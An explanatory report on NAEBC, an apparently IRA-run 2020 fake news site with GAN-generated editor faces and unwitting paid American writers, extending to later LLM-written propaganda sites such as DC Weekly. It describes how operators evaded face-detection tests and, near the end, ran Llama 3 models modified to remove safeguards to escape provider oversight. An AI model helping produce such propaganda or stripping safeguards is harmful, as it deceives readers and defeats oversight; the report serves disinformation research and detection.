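# NAEBC: the Russia-linked fake news site of 2020 with AI-generated editors

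## What was NAEBC, and how do we know who ran it?

The Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens (NAEBC) was a website that posed in 2020 as a small right-wing news outlet in Hungary. Its editors were invented, and it was aimed at American readers. On 1 October 2020, about a month before the US presidential election, the news agency Reuters and Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, exposed it as a suspected Russian operation. In the Reuters article *Russian operation masqueraded as right-wing news site to target U.S. voters*, Stubbs (2020) reported that people associated with the Internet Research Agency (IRA) ran the site, citing two people familiar with an FBI investigation. The IRA is the St Petersburg company that US prosecutors charged with interfering in the 2016 election. Graphika's *Step into My Parler*, published the same day, reconstructed the site's history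 from what its operators had left in public view.

Graphika counted 53 articles about the United States that NAEBC ran between 2 July and 25 September, and none about Hungary. The articles attacked Joe Biden, criticised the Black Lives Matter movement and praised Kyle Rittenhouse, the teenager charged with fatally shooting two protesters in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Five personas (invented people with names, biographies and accounts on more than one platform) posed as the staff. They promoted the site on Twitter, but much more on Gab and Parler, two smaller, lightly moderated social networks with largely right-wing users. Real Americans wrote some of the articles for pay, apparently without knowing who was paying them.

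### The IRA after 2016

In a May 2021 threat report, Facebook defined influence operations as coordinated efforts "to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". The people behind the operations described here also hid their identities, so others had to work out who they were. Analysts call this judgment an attribution, and a good one includes the evidence for it and a degree of confidence.

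The IRA became known for a very large operation. According to *Characterizing Search-Engine Traffic to Internet Research Agency Web Properties* (2020), it spent at least $100,000 on Facebook advertising between June 2015 and August 2017 and sent millions of tweets, promoting hundreds of web domains and Facebook groups across the political spectrum. Special Counsel Robert Mueller indicted the company in February 2018. The indictment alleges that by mid-2016 the operation was supporting Donald Trump and disparaging Hillary Clinton, and it cites an instruction to staff to criticise Clinton and the other candidates, except Trump and Bernie Sanders. Graphika's *Posing as Patriots* (2021) records that former employees, Russian journalists and US prosecutors all name the financier Yevgeny Prigozhin as the man behind the agency.

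Nothing that researchers have tied to the IRA in 2020 came near that size. By then Facebook had removed about a dozen networks that it connected to people from the agency, catching them earlier each time, and the newer ones used intermediaries to reach their audience. The clearest case is a network in Ghana fronted by a fake charity called Eliminating Barriers to the Liberation of Africa (EBLA), which had a real office in Accra and whose staff posted about racial equality in the United States. In March 2020 Facebook removed the network's 49 accounts, 69 Pages and 85 Instagram accounts. Local people in Ghana and Nigeria, some knowingly and some not, had run them on behalf of individuals in Russia. GhanaFact's *Facebook report details how a Russia-linked troll farm was set up* (2021) quotes Facebook's later explanation that outsourcing made the posts look authentic, reduced language slips and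 made attribution harder.

PeaceData came next, and it is the most relevant case for NAEBC. It was a website in English and Arabic that claimed to be an independent news outlet based in Romania. Its invented editors recruited freelance journalists to write for left-wing readers without knowing whom they were working for. Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), which made the case public on 1 September, attributes the network to "individuals associated with past activity by the Russian Internet Research Agency". The network had only 13 accounts and two Pages, and spent about $480 on advertising. The English-language Page had a little over 200 followers. Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020), in *IRA Again*, found that the Facebook network served largely to amplify the website, which explains why the operators bothered with such a small network. The operators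 disputed Facebook's findings and insisted that PeaceData was an independent news site, according to WISH-TV's *After FBI tip, Facebook says it uncovered Russian meddling in US election*.

There was at least one more such outlet that autumn. On 24 September, DFRLab's *Disinformation campaign removed by Facebook linked to Russia’s Internet Research Agency* (2020) described an outlet that posed as an independent think tank based mainly in Turkey. It also recruited outside writers and had almost no following on Facebook.

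### From registration to exposure, June to October 2020

The operators registered NAEBC's domain on 23 June 2020 and published the first articles on 2 July. On 14 July they opened the site's official Twitter account. Two days later a persona called Leo presented the site on Twitter as a successor to Voice of Europe, an anti-migrant blog that had shut down, and promised readers more "uncensored news". By 27 July the first accounts on Gab and Parler were also active. These appeared alongside the Twitter accounts, before Twitter is known to have acted against any of them, so Graphika concluded that the operators wanted to use the smaller platforms in addition to Twitter, not as a refuge from it.

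The site paused publishing between 31 July and 10 August. When it resumed, commissioned and copied articles had almost entirely replaced the operators' own writing.

The operators created a second batch of accounts in the week of 24 August, with four more on Parler, including an official NAEBC one, and two more on Gab. Around the same time, the FBI was alerting the large platforms to PeaceData. Graphika thought the FBI had probably warned them about NAEBC in the same message, and suggested that the operators were strengthening their presence on platforms where they expected less trouble. The dates fit this explanation, but it is a guess about both the FBI's warning and the operators' motives.

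Facebook and Twitter exposed PeaceData on 1 September. Its team closed the site within days, leaving a sign-off article with an obscene headline. NAEBC's operators kept publishing through September and opened another account on each of Gab and Parler. If the same people ran both sites, they kept NAEBC going for four weeks after losing PeaceData, with very few changes.

On 28 September Reuters emailed the addresses on the NAEBC site to ask for comment. Within hours the operators began removing the site's name from their personas' profiles. On Parler, they dropped "NAEBC" from the user names of Leo and the supposed managing editor, Alan, and deleted the whole biography of the supposed assistant editor, Nora Berka. They also deleted 8 of the 16 comments in which Leo had approached other users. They left the site and the main NAEBC accounts unchanged, and were still posting on Gab and Parler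 on 1 October, when the two exposés appeared.

This clean-up is some of the best evidence in the case that a single team controlled all the accounts and did not want readers to connect them. Reuters had written to a news outlet, and supposedly separate people on two social networks reacted together. Real journalists who had just learned of an accusation might have argued or resigned. It is hard to explain what happened any other way, but it is not evidence of where the team was based.

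By then the large platforms had already acted against NAEBC. Twitter had suspended the official account and one in Nora Berka's name before Reuters got in touch, and it was blocking links to the site as "potentially harmful". An archived copy of the official account from 26 August shows 191 followers. LinkedIn had suspended three NAEBC accounts. Facebook told Stubbs that it had stopped one attempt to create an NAEBC account and had blocked people from sharing the website. Parler and Gab had taken no action.

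### The evidence that the IRA was behind it

The most direct evidence comes from Stubbs's two sources, who named the IRA without qualification and were in a position to know what the FBI believed. But they were anonymous, Stubbs cites no document from the investigation, and the FBI declined to comment. The FBI had said more about PeaceData, confirming in a statement carried by Good Morning America that it had supplied information on that network. A senior US security official also told Stubbs that Russian operatives were increasingly recruiting "unwitting Americans" to write and post for them. This matches what NAEBC did, but the remark was about Russian practice in general and adds little about who ran the site.

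The platforms' findings are less clear than later accounts suggest. Facebook's August report attributes PeaceData to people from the IRA and does not mention NAEBC. Facebook's *October 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) lists 14 networks that the company removed that month, but neither NAEBC nor any network from Russia is among them. In comments reported by Stubbs, Facebook described its actions against the site but did not say who ran it. Facebook's attribution of NAEBC to the IRA appears later, in second-hand accounts. In June 2021 Menn wrote for Reuters that "Facebook experts" had tied NAEBC to the IRA. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Bad Reputation* (2022) repeats the attribution under Facebook's new name, Meta, using the same wording Facebook had used for PeaceData, and adds that US law enforcement reportedly agreed. Neither text quotes the company or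 gives its reasons.

Facebook may have left NAEBC out of its monthly reports because they count the accounts and Pages it has removed. If it stopped NAEBC at the first attempted account, there was no network to count. But stopping the site that early may also have left Facebook with less evidence of who ran it. A platform's attribution deserves weight because the company can see things that outsiders cannot, such as where its users log in from. Facebook had 13 accounts and two Pages to examine for PeaceData, but it may have had only a single failed registration for NAEBC, unless it found links to accounts it already knew.

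The other companies said less. Paul Rockwell, LinkedIn's head of trust and safety, said the suspensions were part of the company's regular work against "state-sponsored activity", but did not name a state. Twitter, which had attributed PeaceData to Russian state actors, declined to comment on NAEBC.

Graphika's comparison of the two sites is the only part of the evidence that an outsider can check. "PeaceData" sounds like an obscene Russian word of praise, and "NAEBC" resembles another obscene word, for a scam. The name of the Ghanaian front, EBLA, matches a third obscenity. One such name could be an accident, but three look like a private joke among Russian speakers. Both sites claimed a base in Europe, had supposed editors in the Netherlands and devoted much of their coverage to the United States. Both ran personas on LinkedIn with computer-generated faces, paid freelancers and made language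 errors typical of Russian speakers. The operators of both sites also gave excuses for their anonymity. PeaceData's cited powerful enemies, while Leo cited EU laws and described the team as a "group of friends from certain European country".

Other items on Graphika's list are much weaker evidence. Several personas on both sites had names beginning with "Al", which could easily be chance. Graphika points out that generated faces were already popular with other influence operations. The hiring of writers is stronger evidence of a Russian operation than of the IRA in particular. In Facebook's *October 7 2020 Press Call Transcript* (2020), Nathaniel Gleicher, the company's head of security policy, says that the Russian operations it removed in September had also tried to hire contributors. He connects those networks to actors from earlier election interference, including people involved in DCLeaks,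 the hack-and-leak operation of 2016.

PeaceData courted Sanders supporters by telling them that Biden was too far to the right, while NAEBC courted Trump supporters by telling them that Biden was dangerous. Together, the two sites followed the 2016 instruction to IRA staff almost exactly, with Biden in Clinton's place.

NAEBC did not match PeaceData perfectly. PeaceData began by copying articles and gradually moved to commissioned work, whereas NAEBC's operators began by writing their own. Graphika inferred that either two teams ran the sites, or one team started on NAEBC once PeaceData had enough freelancers. It also said that the open-source evidence "cannot provide a definitive attribution", and claimed only that the similarities between the sites supported the hypothesis that NAEBC was an IRA operation.

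### How far the attribution holds

The dates make it hard to believe that somebody copied the IRA's habits to embarrass Russia or confuse investigators. NAEBC's operators registered their domain ten weeks before Facebook exposed PeaceData, and they were already publishing freelancers' work in August. An imitator would have had to identify PeaceData as an IRA site and study how it worked before the public had any reason to suspect it. Of the similarities, only the obscene name could have been copied from published material, since the Ghana network had been public knowledge since March.

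A more serious problem is that the sources are not independent. Reuters told Graphika's analysts about NAEBC and its likely relationship to PeaceData, so they began the comparison knowing what they were expected to find. Reuters had its information from people familiar with the FBI's investigation. Facebook's investigation of PeaceData also began with an FBI tip, and the platforms may have learned of NAEBC the same way. It is quite possible that almost everything in print about who ran NAEBC goes back to one investigation whose evidence nobody outside has seen. Agreement between Reuters, Facebook and Graphika should therefore count for much less than three separate discoveries would.

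It is still some evidence. Facebook reported that its own inquiry into PeaceData found the links to the IRA, whatever prompted that inquiry. Graphika's comparison rests on dates, names and articles from public web pages, and a tip-off cannot have put them there. In 2022, accounts from the same campaign promoted entities publicly linked to Prigozhin, which Ronzaud, Stubbs and Williams count as further evidence for the attribution in *Same Schmitz, Different Day*. Stubbs, the reporter who broke the NAEBC story, had left Reuters for Graphika by June 2021, so this later work is not independent either.

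The link between NAEBC and PeaceData is therefore the strongest part of the case. People from the IRA probably ran both sites, but the public cannot check the best evidence for this. There is almost no published evidence on whether anyone in the Russian government ordered NAEBC or knew of it.

The Kremlin's denial addressed only that last point. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told Reuters that he knew nothing about NAEBC or PeaceData and that "the Russian state does not engage in such activity". Stubbs's sources had named people around a nominally private company, so they could have been right even if Peskov was telling the truth. Asked about the site's connections to Russia, the person who answered NAEBC's email as Nora Berka gave only a weak denial, "I have no idea what does NAEBC have to do with it", and declined to speak by phone or video.

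## How were the editors invented, and how were their faces recognised as fake?

The face on Nora Berka's LinkedIn profile almost certainly belonged to no real person, so the person who answered NAEBC's email under that name had good reason to refuse a video call. Only three of the site's five personas had a human face, and Graphika judged that a GAN (generative adversarial network, a machine-learning method that can produce photorealistic faces) had made all three.

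| Persona | Claimed role | Claimed location | Profile picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | Managing editor | Amsterdam | None found |
| Niels | Editor | Amsterdam | Generated face |
| Nora | Assistant editor | Győr, Hungary | Generated face, found only through LinkedIn |
| Alex | Associate editor | None, but a banner photograph of Bremen | Generated face |
| Leo, or Leopold | "Working on" the site | "From the Alps" | Pagan and Viking-style symbols |

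The operators put little work into the biographies. Alex was a "Writer | Activist | Political Commentator" and Nora a "free speech activist". Alan's Parler profile described him as a father of two whom Twitter and Facebook had permanently banned. Graphika read this as an appeal to Parler users who really had been banned from those sites. The claim would also explain why nobody could find Alan on either one.

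The operators took more care over the profiles' other pictures. Nora's profile had a photograph of Budapest in spring, Alex's showed Bremen's town hall, and Leo's had a stock picture of edelweiss. On Gab and Parler, Leo's profile picture was the hammer of Thor surrounded by the Elder Futhark, an ancient Germanic runic alphabet. Far-right extremists make heavy use of both the hammer and the runes. The image suited the audience, and nobody could test it for signs of forgery.

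### Why use a face that belongs to nobody?

A stolen photograph is easy to trace with a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of the picture online and may lead to the real person. Researchers had long used this technique to catch propagandists, and Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020* describes generated faces as a response to it. A newly generated face has no earlier copies to find. There is also no real person to complain that their photo was stolen, as Ben Nimmo pointed out in Bond's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022). Nimmo was the first author of Graphika's PeaceData report and had since moved to Meta.

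NAEBC's operators protected only the faces in this way. Graphika traced the view of Budapest to its photographer and found a match for the picture of Bremen. These matches prove little by themselves, since many real people use other people's landscape photos on their profiles.

### How a GAN makes a face

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and the police. One neural network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into a picture. A second, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a picture is real, given either a real one from a training collection or one from the generator. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate real pictures from generated ones more accurately and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator rates its pictures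 as more likely to be real.

Write G(z) for the picture that the generator makes from random numbers z, and D(x) for the probability that the discriminator assigns to picture x being real. The two networks then pull one quantity in opposite directions:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E means an average, over real pictures in the first term and over random inputs in the second. V is high when the discriminator gives real pictures a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0, so training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. In theory, training ends when generated pictures have the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs ½ for every picture, but actual training falls short of this. After training, anyone with the generator can feed in new random numbers and get a new face.

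The best-known face generator of this kind is StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) developed at the chip company NVIDIA and described in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. It builds a portrait in stages, from 4 by 4 pixels up to 1,024 by 1,024. The coarse stages determine the pose and general shape of the face, while the fine ones mainly determine colour and small detail. Using it soon required no technical skill. According to Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, the website thispersondoesnotexist.com began offering StyleGAN faces in February 2019, with a new one each time a visitor refreshed the page. Graphika did not establish where NAEBC's operators got their editors' faces.

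The fixed position of the eyes comes from the training pictures. *FreeStyleGAN* (2021) explains how StyleGAN's developers prepared their collection of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Software located 68 points on each face and used them to crop and resample the photograph so that the features fell in standard places. Every real picture used to train the discriminator therefore had its eyes in nearly the same position, and the discriminator could easily have rejected a generated face with eyes anywhere else. The generator learned to put them there too, whatever the age or sex of the face. The alignment greatly improved the quality of the portraits, but it also restricted what the generator could produce, which made the faces easy to recognise as fake.

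### Graphika's test, and how far to trust it

Graphika overlaid translucent copies of the pictures of Alex, Niels and Nora and found that the eyes lined up, which would not normally happen with three ordinary snapshots. The analysts also looked for distorted backgrounds and mismatched ears, glasses or earrings. In a report on a Chinese operation, quoted by the Philippine news site Rappler, Graphika explained that these flaws occur because the backgrounds of photographs vary far more than the layout of a human face. A generator can therefore learn to place facial features much more reliably than it can learn to produce a realistic background.

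Nimmo and colleagues had used the same method on PeaceData a month earlier. They superimposed the faces of six of its personas at 35% opacity, found that the eyes lined up, and concluded with high confidence that all six came from a GAN. Two of the six wore glasses whose arms joined the frame differently on the left and right. Facebook was slightly more cautious and said the photographs were "likely" produced by such techniques.

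Graphika then superimposed all nine faces from the two sites, and the eyes lined up again. This adds very little to the case that the same people ran both sites, because any portrait from the same kind of generator would have lined up with these nine, whoever had downloaded it.

Graphika called the eye alignment "an imperfect indicator but often a telling one". Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) tested its accuracy in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*. They measured how far each eye was from its usual place in a generated face, added the two distances and scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. A cut-off of 0.02 caught every picture in a set of 10,000 known GAN faces, and 99.4% of those on 1,420 fake Twitter accounts they had collected. Among 254,275 randomly sampled active accounts, it flagged 1,181. Two people checked these by hand and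 agreed that only 113 were likely to have generated faces. Around nine in ten of the flagged accounts therefore probably had real photographs in which the eyes happened to fall in the right place.

This weakens the NAEBC finding less than it seems to. Generated faces were so rare on Twitter that even a small rate of coincidence produced more false alarms than hits. About 84,000 of the sampled profiles had a single detectable face, so a real portrait had a little over a 1% chance of passing the test. The chance that three real portraits picked at random would all pass is roughly two in a million. Coincidence is still a poor explanation for NAEBC, although the true figure must be higher there, because headshots of supposed editors are more likely than most Twitter pictures to be centred and facing the camera, and because Graphika judged the overlap by eye.

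The test can also miss generated faces, because cropping or shifting a picture moves the eyes. Some operators do this unintentionally when they upload a picture. Ricker and colleagues searched nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures with a classifier they had trained for the purpose, and found 7,723 generated faces. The eye test would have missed 440 generated pictures in that collection because the faces were out of position.

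Graphika's *Portrait Mode* describes a later operation that disguised its personas' generated faces by pasting them onto photographs of other people's bodies. In one picture, the body came from a blog post about business clothes and the background from the University of Baghdad's website. The usual signs of a generated face were hard to see until the analysts centred the face and laid four new GAN faces over it. The eyes then lined up almost exactly. NAEBC's operators apparently used their editors' faces much as the generator produced them.

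Even a picture that is certainly generated does not make an account fake, as Ricker and colleagues point out. A real person might use one for privacy. That explanation is weak for NAEBC, which attached the faces to named editors with job titles and expected readers to take them for staff. The faces are good evidence that somebody was deceiving those readers, but they do not indicate who.

### How the disguise became a warning sign

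NAEBC's operators were early users of generated faces, though not the first. In December 2019, Graphika and DFRLab (2019) exposed dozens of Facebook accounts with generated profile pictures, which they called the first large-scale use they knew of. The accounts promoted The Beauty of Life, an outlet that Facebook linked to the Epoch Media Group. Nimmo and colleagues had not seen IRA-linked accounts use generated faces before PeaceData, which Facebook exposed nine months later. Brookings counted at least seven takedowns of networks with such pictures in 2020, including one network run by a student group linked to the Communist Party of Cuba. Bond reported that by 2022, more than two-thirds of the influence operations that Meta removed were using them.

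As AI-generated faces became common, investigators got better at spotting them. Nimmo told Bond that after looking at 200 or 300, "your eyeballs start to spot them". He thought the faces had become counterproductive, because an operator who used one to hide gave trained investigators a reason to look at the account.

Ordinary users had no such training, and Bond cites a study in which people had only a 50% chance of telling a generated face from a real one. Ricker and colleagues cite an experiment with LinkedIn profiles that used generated faces or text, in which participants accepted 43% of connection requests even after being told about fake accounts. So the faces may have been good enough to fool NAEBC's readers, even though Graphika recognised them as fake.

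### Faces from newer generators

The operators of a similar site today would have better tools, such as diffusion models. These start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges, usually guided by a written description. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) shows that they give users much more control than older GAN websites, which only produced a random face. The user can choose the pose and the setting, and can change or remove a pair of glasses.

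For the same reason, the eyes no longer have to fall in the same place in every image. Yang and colleagues warn that their method may not work on faces made by diffusion models. If Graphika's overlay showed no alignment in a new set of faces, that would be almost no evidence that they were real. The test is still worth running because some operations still use GANs. In late 2023, DFRLab found both GAN faces and newer ones in a network that promoted the president of the COP28 climate summit.

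Other operations have moved on to portraits that show more than a face. Fake Facebook accounts that attacked Moldova's pro-European government used pictures that included the upper body, made with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, but the operators left the program's watermark in the corner. A campaign that Meta and OpenAI attributed to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, used lifelike portraits made with diffusion models for more than 100 accounts on X. Several accounts showed recognisably the same man with small variations, so DFRLab suspected that the portraits came from Midjourney, an image generator that makes four pictures at a time and can vary a character.

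Analysts can therefore still learn a lot by comparing pictures across accounts, as Graphika did, but they now look for repeated characters and similar compositions. Single pictures can also have flaws, such as the badly drawn hands, misspelled text, irregular fabric patterns, and overly perfect skin and lighting that DFRLab lists. These flaws will probably disappear, as DFRLab already found that some were becoming rarer, just as the mismatched earrings of the GAN faces had.

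Recent studies disagree about how well people can recognise the new faces. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 adults a mixture of real portraits and ones made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. They were right 85% of the time on average, though accuracy fell with age. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 users, who were right only 54% of the time on Midjourney pictures. The choice of images probably explains much of the gap, since Pavão deliberately selected difficult ones. An influence operation can likewise discard any face that looks wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people often do no better than chance at identifying deepfakes. I expect accuracy in everyday use to be below 85%, since a user scrolling past a small profile picture has not been asked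 whether it is real.

Automatic detectors work well on the kinds of picture they were built for and less well on others. When Ricker and colleagues ran three detectors on faces that had passed through Twitter's image processing, the best detector's score fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.92, where 0.5 is guesswork. Developers can train detectors on a wider range of images. *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (2023) describes one built with 120,000 real LinkedIn photographs and 105,900 faces from five GANs and five diffusion generators. But new generators keep appearing, so such a collection soon goes out of date.

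General-purpose AI models are now better than most people at detecting AI-generated portraits. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on the same kind of portraits that Kim and Kim had shown to people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, against 88.5% for adults in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detected all 132 generated portraits but also classified 22.7% of the real photographs as fake. Across all the models, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once when the researchers repeated the test, mostly with different labelled examples.

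False alarms matter far more on a social network, where few faces are generated, than in a test where half the score depends on generated faces. Ricker and colleagues found that about 0.05% of Twitter profile pictures were generated. At that rate, a million portraits would include about 520 generated faces. A model with Claude Fable 5's error rate would find all of them but also wrongly flag about 227,000 real people. GPT-5.6 Sol made no false alarms in a pilot run at its highest reasoning setting, but the test contained only 66 real photographs, too few to show how it would perform across a whole platform.

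## Where did the articles come from, and why did real Americans write them?

The people behind NAEBC's invented editors apparently wrote the site's first articles themselves. Graphika counted 21 in July, some with a persona's byline and some with none, and found no earlier copies online. The first began "We came into the time where unjustifiable violence is being celebrated", and later ones referred to "the conservative politicians" and a "second term in the office". Russian has no words for "a" and "the", and analysts had seen the same mistakes in earlier IRA operations. But a Polish or Czech speaker could make them too, so they are better evidence of the writers' first language than of their employer.

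Another July article contains the phrase "sorted out huge scope opposition". This looks more like the result of software replacing each word of "organised large-scale resistance" with a synonym than a Russian speaker's error. If so, the operators had disguised some copied text, and a search for the exact words would not have found the original.

After the pause in early August, the site published both commissioned articles and pieces copied, with credit, from other websites. Most of the copies came from right-wing sites, but three came from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which risked exposing the Russian connection the site was hiding. The operators published only two more articles of their own, about accusations against Muslims in Switzerland and France. Graphika thought the operators probably wanted to keep looking like a European newsroom.

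That appearance was thin, because NAEBC ran only nine articles on European countries and one each on Turkey and Canada, compared with 53 on the United States. The American articles were mostly about race, protest and crime, and always portrayed minorities and liberals negatively. Two commissioned pieces in early September defended Kyle Rittenhouse, and one called him a "folk hero". Few articles discussed the election directly.

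### From open invitation to commission

The operators first advertised for writers publicly, posting open invitations on NAEBC's Twitter account and Alex's Gab account. Nora's Parler profile included the words "Become a contributing". Increasingly, Alex, Nora and Leo also approached individual bloggers on Gab and Parler, asking them to write for the site or share existing work. Leo asked one video blogger for "short stories" to accompany the videos so that NAEBC could repost them. Some people never replied. Recruiting did bring in new articles, and in other cases the site republished a blogger's existing work after such an exchange.

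NAEBC commissioned articles by email. According to messages that Stubbs saw, it paid $50 to $75 an article and sent the money promptly by online transfer. Graphika's figures imply about 43 articles between the August pause and 25 September. Even if the operators had paid $75 for every one, including the copies, they would have spent only about $3,200.

In late August, the person writing as Nora Berka emailed a paid contributor to request a story about calls to defund the police, which had followed nationwide protests over police killings of Black men. The writer was to ask "how American citizens are supposed to protect themselves without police", and to mention increased gun purchases and incidents of violence and shootings. Berka also wanted the article to say that many Democrats supported defunding, and added, "And in case if they win 2020, it can happen." The article would have looked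 like a story about crime, but its purpose was to make readers fear a Democratic victory. Counting only the articles that discuss the election therefore probably understates how much of the site's work was about it.

Graphika compared one published article with the emailed instructions for it. The operators had suggested the topic, stressed that the article should mention Democratic policies, and laid out four main lines of argument, three of which appeared in the article. This is good evidence that the operators tried to control the content, but weaker evidence that they succeeded, since a right-wing writer might well have made some of the same points unprompted.

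### Who the writers were, and what they knew

Stubbs and Graphika each identified three real contributors, almost certainly the same three people, since the descriptions match closely. Two were established right-wing writers whose blogs focused strongly on race. The third was an amateur who celebrated a first published article online.

It is fair to call these three writers "apparently unwitting", though the evidence is limited. One told Stubbs, on condition of anonymity, that they had worked for NAEBC for a month without knowing about its Russian backing. Stubbs quotes no such statement from the other two. Graphika had only contributors' public posts, in which one placed the site in Hungary and another in Europe. A writer who knew the truth could have repeated the cover story and would have had every reason to deny knowing. But people who knew they were working for a covert Russian operation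 probably would not have advertised the connection under their own names, and the operators had nothing to gain by telling them.

Nobody has published an account of why the writers agreed to contribute. The fee is unlikely to have been the main attraction for the two established authors, who had other places to publish. NAEBC gave them another outlet for opinions they already held, and gave the beginner a byline.

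PeaceData's freelancers have explained themselves much more fully. Reuters interviewed six of them for *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign*. PeaceData's staff had approached them online, usually by private message on Twitter or LinkedIn, and offered $100 to $250 an article. All six said they had known nothing about Russian backing. Some saw the work as easy money during the pandemic, and others hoped for a break in journalism. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) found that every reporter it described had a vulnerability of this kind, and that layoffs had made it nearly impossible for inexperienced freelancers to get started.

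CNN's *How an American who lost his job due to Covid-19 got roped* (2020) describes a typical case. A 26-year-old aspiring writer in Brooklyn had lost his restaurant job when a PeaceData persona called Alex Lacusta offered him a regular paid column. He wrote three articles that any independent left-wing site might have run, on subjects such as the QAnon conspiracy theory and military spending, and was paid $100 for each.

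The freelancers disagreed about how much PeaceData interfered. Some told Reuters they received no overt political direction. Another, who had written about Turkey and Julian Assange, said the editors "kept asking for more focus on political topics with a particular spin". Both accounts could be true, because an editor has little to change when a writer already takes the desired line. One journalist even mentioned Russian interference in the 2016 election in an article about Chinese influence in New Zealand. The persona Alice Schultz thanked her warmly and complained about meddling by totalitarian countries "like China (or Russia)".

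### What the operators gained and risked

Hiring real writers had much the same advantages as the earlier outsourcing to Ghana, but Nimmo and colleagues pointed out that every writer was also a potential witness. That risk proved real for both PeaceData and NAEBC. Within days of PeaceData's exposure, its freelancers were describing their recruitment, pay and editing to reporters. Stubbs does not say who supplied the NAEBC emails, but the contributors are the obvious source. The freelancers had removed the operators' own English from the website, but it was still visible in the instructions the operators sent them.

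Real bylines also helped PeaceData place its articles elsewhere. Lacusta pitched all three of the Brooklyn writer's pieces to CounterPunch, an independent left-wing American magazine, which declined them. Nimmo and colleagues found that another American site, Popular Resistance, had published five PeaceData articles. The British site Left Foot Forward (2020) published one in good faith, and its author retracted it after Facebook's announcement. An operator who wants to place articles in other publications may therefore tolerate an occasional sentence about Russian interference. No published evidence suggests that NAEBC tried to place its articles elsewhere.

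### What was deceptive about sincere articles?

Nimmo and colleagues found no sign that PeaceData's freelancers were insincere, and NAEBC's bloggers had written similar pieces before anyone from the site contacted them. One could argue that little deception took place, since political magazines also choose writers for their views, suggest angles and pay small fees, and Russian funding does not make an argument about policing any better or worse.

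But the site deceived readers about who had chosen the arguments and why. Readers thought a small group of European conservatives had chosen what they considered important. If the same organisation ran PeaceData, it was paying for attacks on Biden from both the left and the right, so neither site's selection reflected its editors' convictions. A reader who knew this could still have agreed with every article, but would have had good reason to wonder what the editors had left out.

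The writers were deceived as well. The Brooklyn freelancer believed what he wrote, but he told CNN that he did not want "any association with an authoritarian regime". He would presumably have refused the work if he had known it was for a Russian operation.

Exposing the operation then harmed people who had done nothing dishonest. According to an article excerpted by the Social Science Research Council, early coverage portrayed PeaceData's contributors as rubes, unwitting agents or desperate freelancers. CounterPunch's managing editor told CNN that such operations cast doubt on independent media in general, especially outlets critical of the US government. That harm is a good reason to criticise the people who commissioned the articles without dismissing the opinions in them as Russian.

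### Replacing the freelancers with language models

Three years after NAEBC, another Russia-linked site aimed at Americans produced far more text with no real journalists on its staff. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied the site, DC Weekly, which posed as a US news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and from RT. On 20 September, they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the wording suddenly became original and one article published that day named the model.

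The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, an average of about 94 a day, compared with less than one a day at NAEBC. After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period beforehand. Its range of subjects also widened. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the mix of topics in each article and calculated its entropy, which is higher when the mix is more even. The average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. They could not rule out that the operators had made other changes at the same time.

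To test whether quality had suffered, they showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

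The study does not show that a model could have replaced NAEBC's bloggers, because the older DC Weekly articles were copied rather than commissioned. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) came closer by comparing GPT-3's text with articles by foreign propagandists. The model's articles were highly persuasive, and under some conditions they matched the originals once a person had edited the prompts or selected the best output. Neither study tested sincere articles by American writers. But both used GPT-3, which is far weaker than today's models, so they probably understate what an operator could now achieve.

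DC Weekly's AI model also needed instructions, and some articles went online with notes about them still attached. According to one note, the article's context "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". Berka had asked for much the same thing in an email that Reuters obtained.

Most of DC Weekly's articles served to make the site look genuine so that it could also carry invented stories, such as one claiming that President Zelenskyy had bought yachts. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, found a similar pattern in a network it calls CopyCop, part of which it attributes to DC Weekly's reported owner. The network's machine-written articles got little or no amplification on social media, and people had probably written the more targeted pieces. The owner has denied that his sites were part of a Russian operation.

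Operators who use a commercial AI model still expose their work to the company that runs it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes banning a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who generated long articles about African politics. OpenAI could read the user's prompts, including edits and detailed feedback in Russian that the user attributed to a manager. African news websites published many of the articles under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who does not appear to exist. Operators can avoid this scrutiny by running a model on their own computers. Recorded Future (2025) found that CopyCop was probably doing so with two versions of Meta's Llama 3 that had been modified to remove their safeguards.

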